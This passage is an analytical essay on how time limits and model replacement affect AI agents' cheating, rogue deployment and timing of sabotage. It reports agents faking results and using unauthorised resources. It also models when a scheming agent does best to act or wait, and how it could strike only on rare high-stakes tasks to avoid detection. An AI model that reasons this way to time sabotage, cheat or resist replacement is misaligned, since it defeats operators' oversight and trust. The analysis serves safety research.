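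The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). AI companies report much lower rates, because cheating becomes this common only when a task is very difficult or impossible.

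These figures compare hard tasks with easier ones, so they don't directly measure the effect of tighter limits. But a limit can make an easy task hard. A three-hour repair can't be finished in a two-hour session, and an agent that has learned to look successful may fake the repair.

A limit can also give an agent a reason to seek more resources. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account for it had no credit left. Opus noticed that the scorer checked only the output, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. 80,000 Hours argues that compute limits are the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. One agent using a free model is weak evidence for this, though METR did conclude that agents at AI companies plausibly had both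 the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment.

More cheating would also make sabotage harder to pick out. Suppose 16% of hurried sessions involved cheating. In 1,000 sessions, a monitor that flagged all 160 cases and one planted flaw would give staff 161 alarms to investigate, only one of which would involve scheming.

AISI's July 2026 test is newer evidence that agents overstep their instructions, but not that limits cause it.

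### Does the agent know how long it has?

A deadline can make an agent hurry, cheat or wait only if the agent knows about it. A language model has no built-in clock. A command that runs for ten minutes may add no more text to its record than one that runs for a second, so the model has to read the time from timestamps or run a command that prints it. It could in principle estimate its token use from the length of its record, but a reliable figure usually requires a counter in the surrounding software.

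The models in PropensityBench didn't have to track anything, because the messages stated the deadline and no real clock was running. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face compared their remaining budgets, so they had at least a rough idea of how much they had left. It's still unknown how accurate that idea was, or how well models judge elapsed time without help.

A limit that cuts off a session prevents unfinished harm even if the agent doesn't know about the limit, but it can make the agent rush only if the agent does know. Suppose the shop's coding agent needs 70 minutes to repair the login and then ten to add the flaw, and the operator secretly picks a limit at random between 60 and 120 minutes. A third of the time, the session ends before the agent finishes the flaw. In half of those cases, the agent has already started on the flaw, and a reviewer might find the partial work.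 In the other half, the login repair is unfinished too.

Researchers could separate the effect of believing time is short from the effect of having less time by giving every agent the same real limit and changing only the time counter it sees. Some agents would see an accurate counter, some would see none, and some would see one that showed half the time they had. If the last group made more mistakes or cheated more than the others, the cause would be the agents' belief about the deadline.

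### The choice between now and later

An agent with aims beyond its current task can also save its attempt for another day. Suppose it has a 20% chance of completing some sabotage unnoticed now and a 50% chance on a later, better occasion. Let *s* be the chance that it still has an opportunity when that occasion comes. If getting caught is no worse for the agent than never getting to try, it should act now when

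chance of success now > *s* × chance of success later.

Here that means 0.2 > 0.5*s*, so waiting is better if *s* is above 0.4. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the operator's policy.

| Situation | Success now | Success later | Agent waits if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No session limit | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Tight limit on the current task only | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Same tight limit on every task | 10% | 25% | 0.4 |
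| No limit, but much better monitoring later | 20% | 10% | Never |

A tight limit favours waiting only if the agent expects a looser one later. If the same limit halves the agent's chance of success on every task, it doesn't change whether the agent should act now or wait. An operator who sometimes loosens the limit for urgent jobs gives a scheming agent a reason to wait.

Replacing the model more often lowers *s*, which favours an early attempt. If the chance of replacement is 5% each month, the model has a 54% chance of still being in service after a year, and waiting that long would be worthwhile. At 10% a month, that chance falls to 28%, and the agent would do better to act immediately.

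Early attempts are less likely to succeed, which may help the operator. Suppose every failed attempt is noticed. If the agent has an 80% chance of still being able to act later (*s* = 0.8), it waits. It then succeeds 40% of the time, gets caught 40% of the time and loses its chance in the remaining 20%. If *s* is 0.3, it acts now, succeeding 20% of the time and getting caught 80% of the time. Frequent replacement therefore halves the agent's chance of success and doubles its chance of being caught. However, each new model may then make its own attempt. If operators learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one of five models succeeded would be 67%.

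The calculation changes if getting caught also harms the agent's goals, for instance because operators then distrust every copy of the model. Suppose that harm is a quarter as large as the benefit of success. An attempt now, with a 0.2 chance of success and a 0.8 chance of getting caught, is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, so the agent should wait if it has any chance of a better occasion. Frequent replacement would no longer push it to act early.

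### Stealth and persistence

The simple rule assumes a single attempt, but an agent that sabotages one task unnoticed can do it again. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses this kind of choice between acting now and waiting, for states that hold a secret means of breaking into a rival's computers. It describes such a resource by two probabilities: Stealth, the chance that it still works in the next period if its owner uses it now, and Persistence, the chance that it still works then if its owner waits.

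The stakes vary from one period to the next, and the owner uses the resource only when they reach some threshold. Let *q* be the share of periods that reach the threshold, *G* the average gain in those periods, *P* the Persistence, *S* the Stealth and *w* a discount for gains that come later. The resource is then worth

*V* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)],

and the best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

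In their example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and *w* is 0.9. If Stealth is half of Persistence, the owner of a resource with a Persistence of 0.1 should use it whatever the stakes, while the owner of one with a Persistence of 1 should wait for stakes of at least 4. Higher Stealth lowers this threshold, because the owner has less to lose by using a resource that will probably survive.

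For an AI agent, the resource is its trusted position. Persistence is the chance that its operators keep it in service if it behaves, and Stealth is the chance that they keep it after an act of sabotage. A time limit that makes sabotage more conspicuous lowers Stealth. If Persistence is 0.8, lowering Stealth from 0.7 to 0.1 raises the best threshold from 1 to 3, so the agent stops attempting sabotage on the two least valuable kinds of task. It makes a third fewer attempts, but their average stakes rise from 3.5 to 4.5.

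Large, rare prizes give the agent even more reason to wait. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same fall in Stealth makes the agent attack only for the top two instead of the top four. An operator who looked for trouble mainly in routine tasks would then find none. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

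Their cases include one hasty attack. Iran struck the oil company Saudi Aramco soon after the discovery of Stuxnet, apparently to show that it would not stay passive. Mistakes in the code suggested hurried work. The attack destroyed data on 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. As with the other human deadlines, it isn't clear that the haste led to the discovery, since such a destructive attack is hard to miss.

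States don't always wait when waiting is the best choice under the model. In 2010 China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports, cut off those exports while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, and China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to save the threat for something more important than the captain's release.

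Current AI agents may also misjudge when to act. METR found them much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an adversary than at software engineering. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling good plans for evading the company's monitors from bad ones. An agent that mistakes a 20% chance of success for 60% will act early even when waiting would serve it better. Such mistakes may expose today's schemers, if there are any, but they give operators little protection against a model with better judgment.

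### Would a later copy do?

All these calculations depend on whose future opportunities the agent counts. Replacement ends its chances if it cares only about what it can do itself, but the agent may lose little if a later model could pursue the same aims.

Let *r* be the chance that, after a replacement, some successor shares the agent's aims and gets an equally good opportunity. The relevant probability then rises from *s* to *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*. If *s* is 0.1, an agent that cares only about itself should act now. For an agent that also counts such successors, an *r* of 0.5 raises the probability to 0.55, so waiting is better. That agent is indifferent at *r* = 1/3.

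Ending a session usually doesn't replace the agent in this sense. The same model runs in the next session, presumably with much the same aims, so *r* is close to 1. A two-hour limit therefore gives the shop's coding agent little reason to act before time runs out, unless it cares specifically about the current session. An agent willing to leave the work to another copy faces real pressure to act only if it will be replaced by a new model or retrained in a way that changes its aims.

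Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains arguments relevant to both taking risks and waiting. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and trained with ordinary methods. He defines schemers as models that perform well in training to gain power "for themselves or other AIs later", so a schemer could be working on behalf of its successors.

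The strongest argument for acting early comes from his doubts about whether waiting would work. Training may keep changing a model's goals even while the model behaves well to protect them, and a model whose goals survive may never gain enough power to justify the wait. These doubts are stronger when companies replace models quickly. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, and by September researchers were testing its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A model that expects a successor with different aims within three months has a low *s* and a low *r*.

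On the other side, Carlsmith considers that AIs might end up with similar values by default, cooperate despite different values, or value AIs in general having power. Any of these would raise *r*. Companies tend to train successive models by similar methods, which makes similar aims more plausible. He worries most about similar values and cooperation, but finds several of these possibilities speculative. Some also require a model with quite specific goals. He also considers a model that values its own survival even if its other values change. Such a model might accept retraining but not replacement, which would give it more reason than most to act early.

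There is little evidence that current models care much about their own continuation. In PropensityBench, threats to the model itself had slightly less effect on average than deadlines or scarce resources, and clearly less on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This is a weak test, because the models had reason to doubt that anyone would replace them. In July 2026, some agents gave up their own runs to help others. But those agents cared about scores, and an agent that cares only about the score on its current task has no reason to put off cheating. Limits may therefore lead to a good deal of misbehavior from agents like these but very little from a patient schemer.

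Waiting is also hard to sustain across many copies of a model. If a model runs in 100,000 sessions and has a one in 10,000 chance in each of misjudging the situation and acting too soon, it would make about ten such attempts. Even a monitor with a 10% chance of catching each attempt would probably catch at least one, as with the repeated attempts in Anthropic's August argument. Frequent use may therefore expose a model that is waiting to act, even without time limits, provided that its copies vary enough to make such mistakes.

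Carlsmith also suggests using time pressure during training. A schemer has to reason about its long-term plans and look for chances to escape, which takes effort away from the task. With less time, this extra reasoning would hurt its performance more, and it would have to do more of that reasoning in text that people can read, so training might favour models that don't scheme. This disadvantage probably shrinks as models learn to reason further without writing anything down. Time pressure could also backfire. 80,000 Hours points out that training reinforces deception whenever a model fakes a solution and isn't caught, and models fake solutions most often when the task is too hard to finish honestly.
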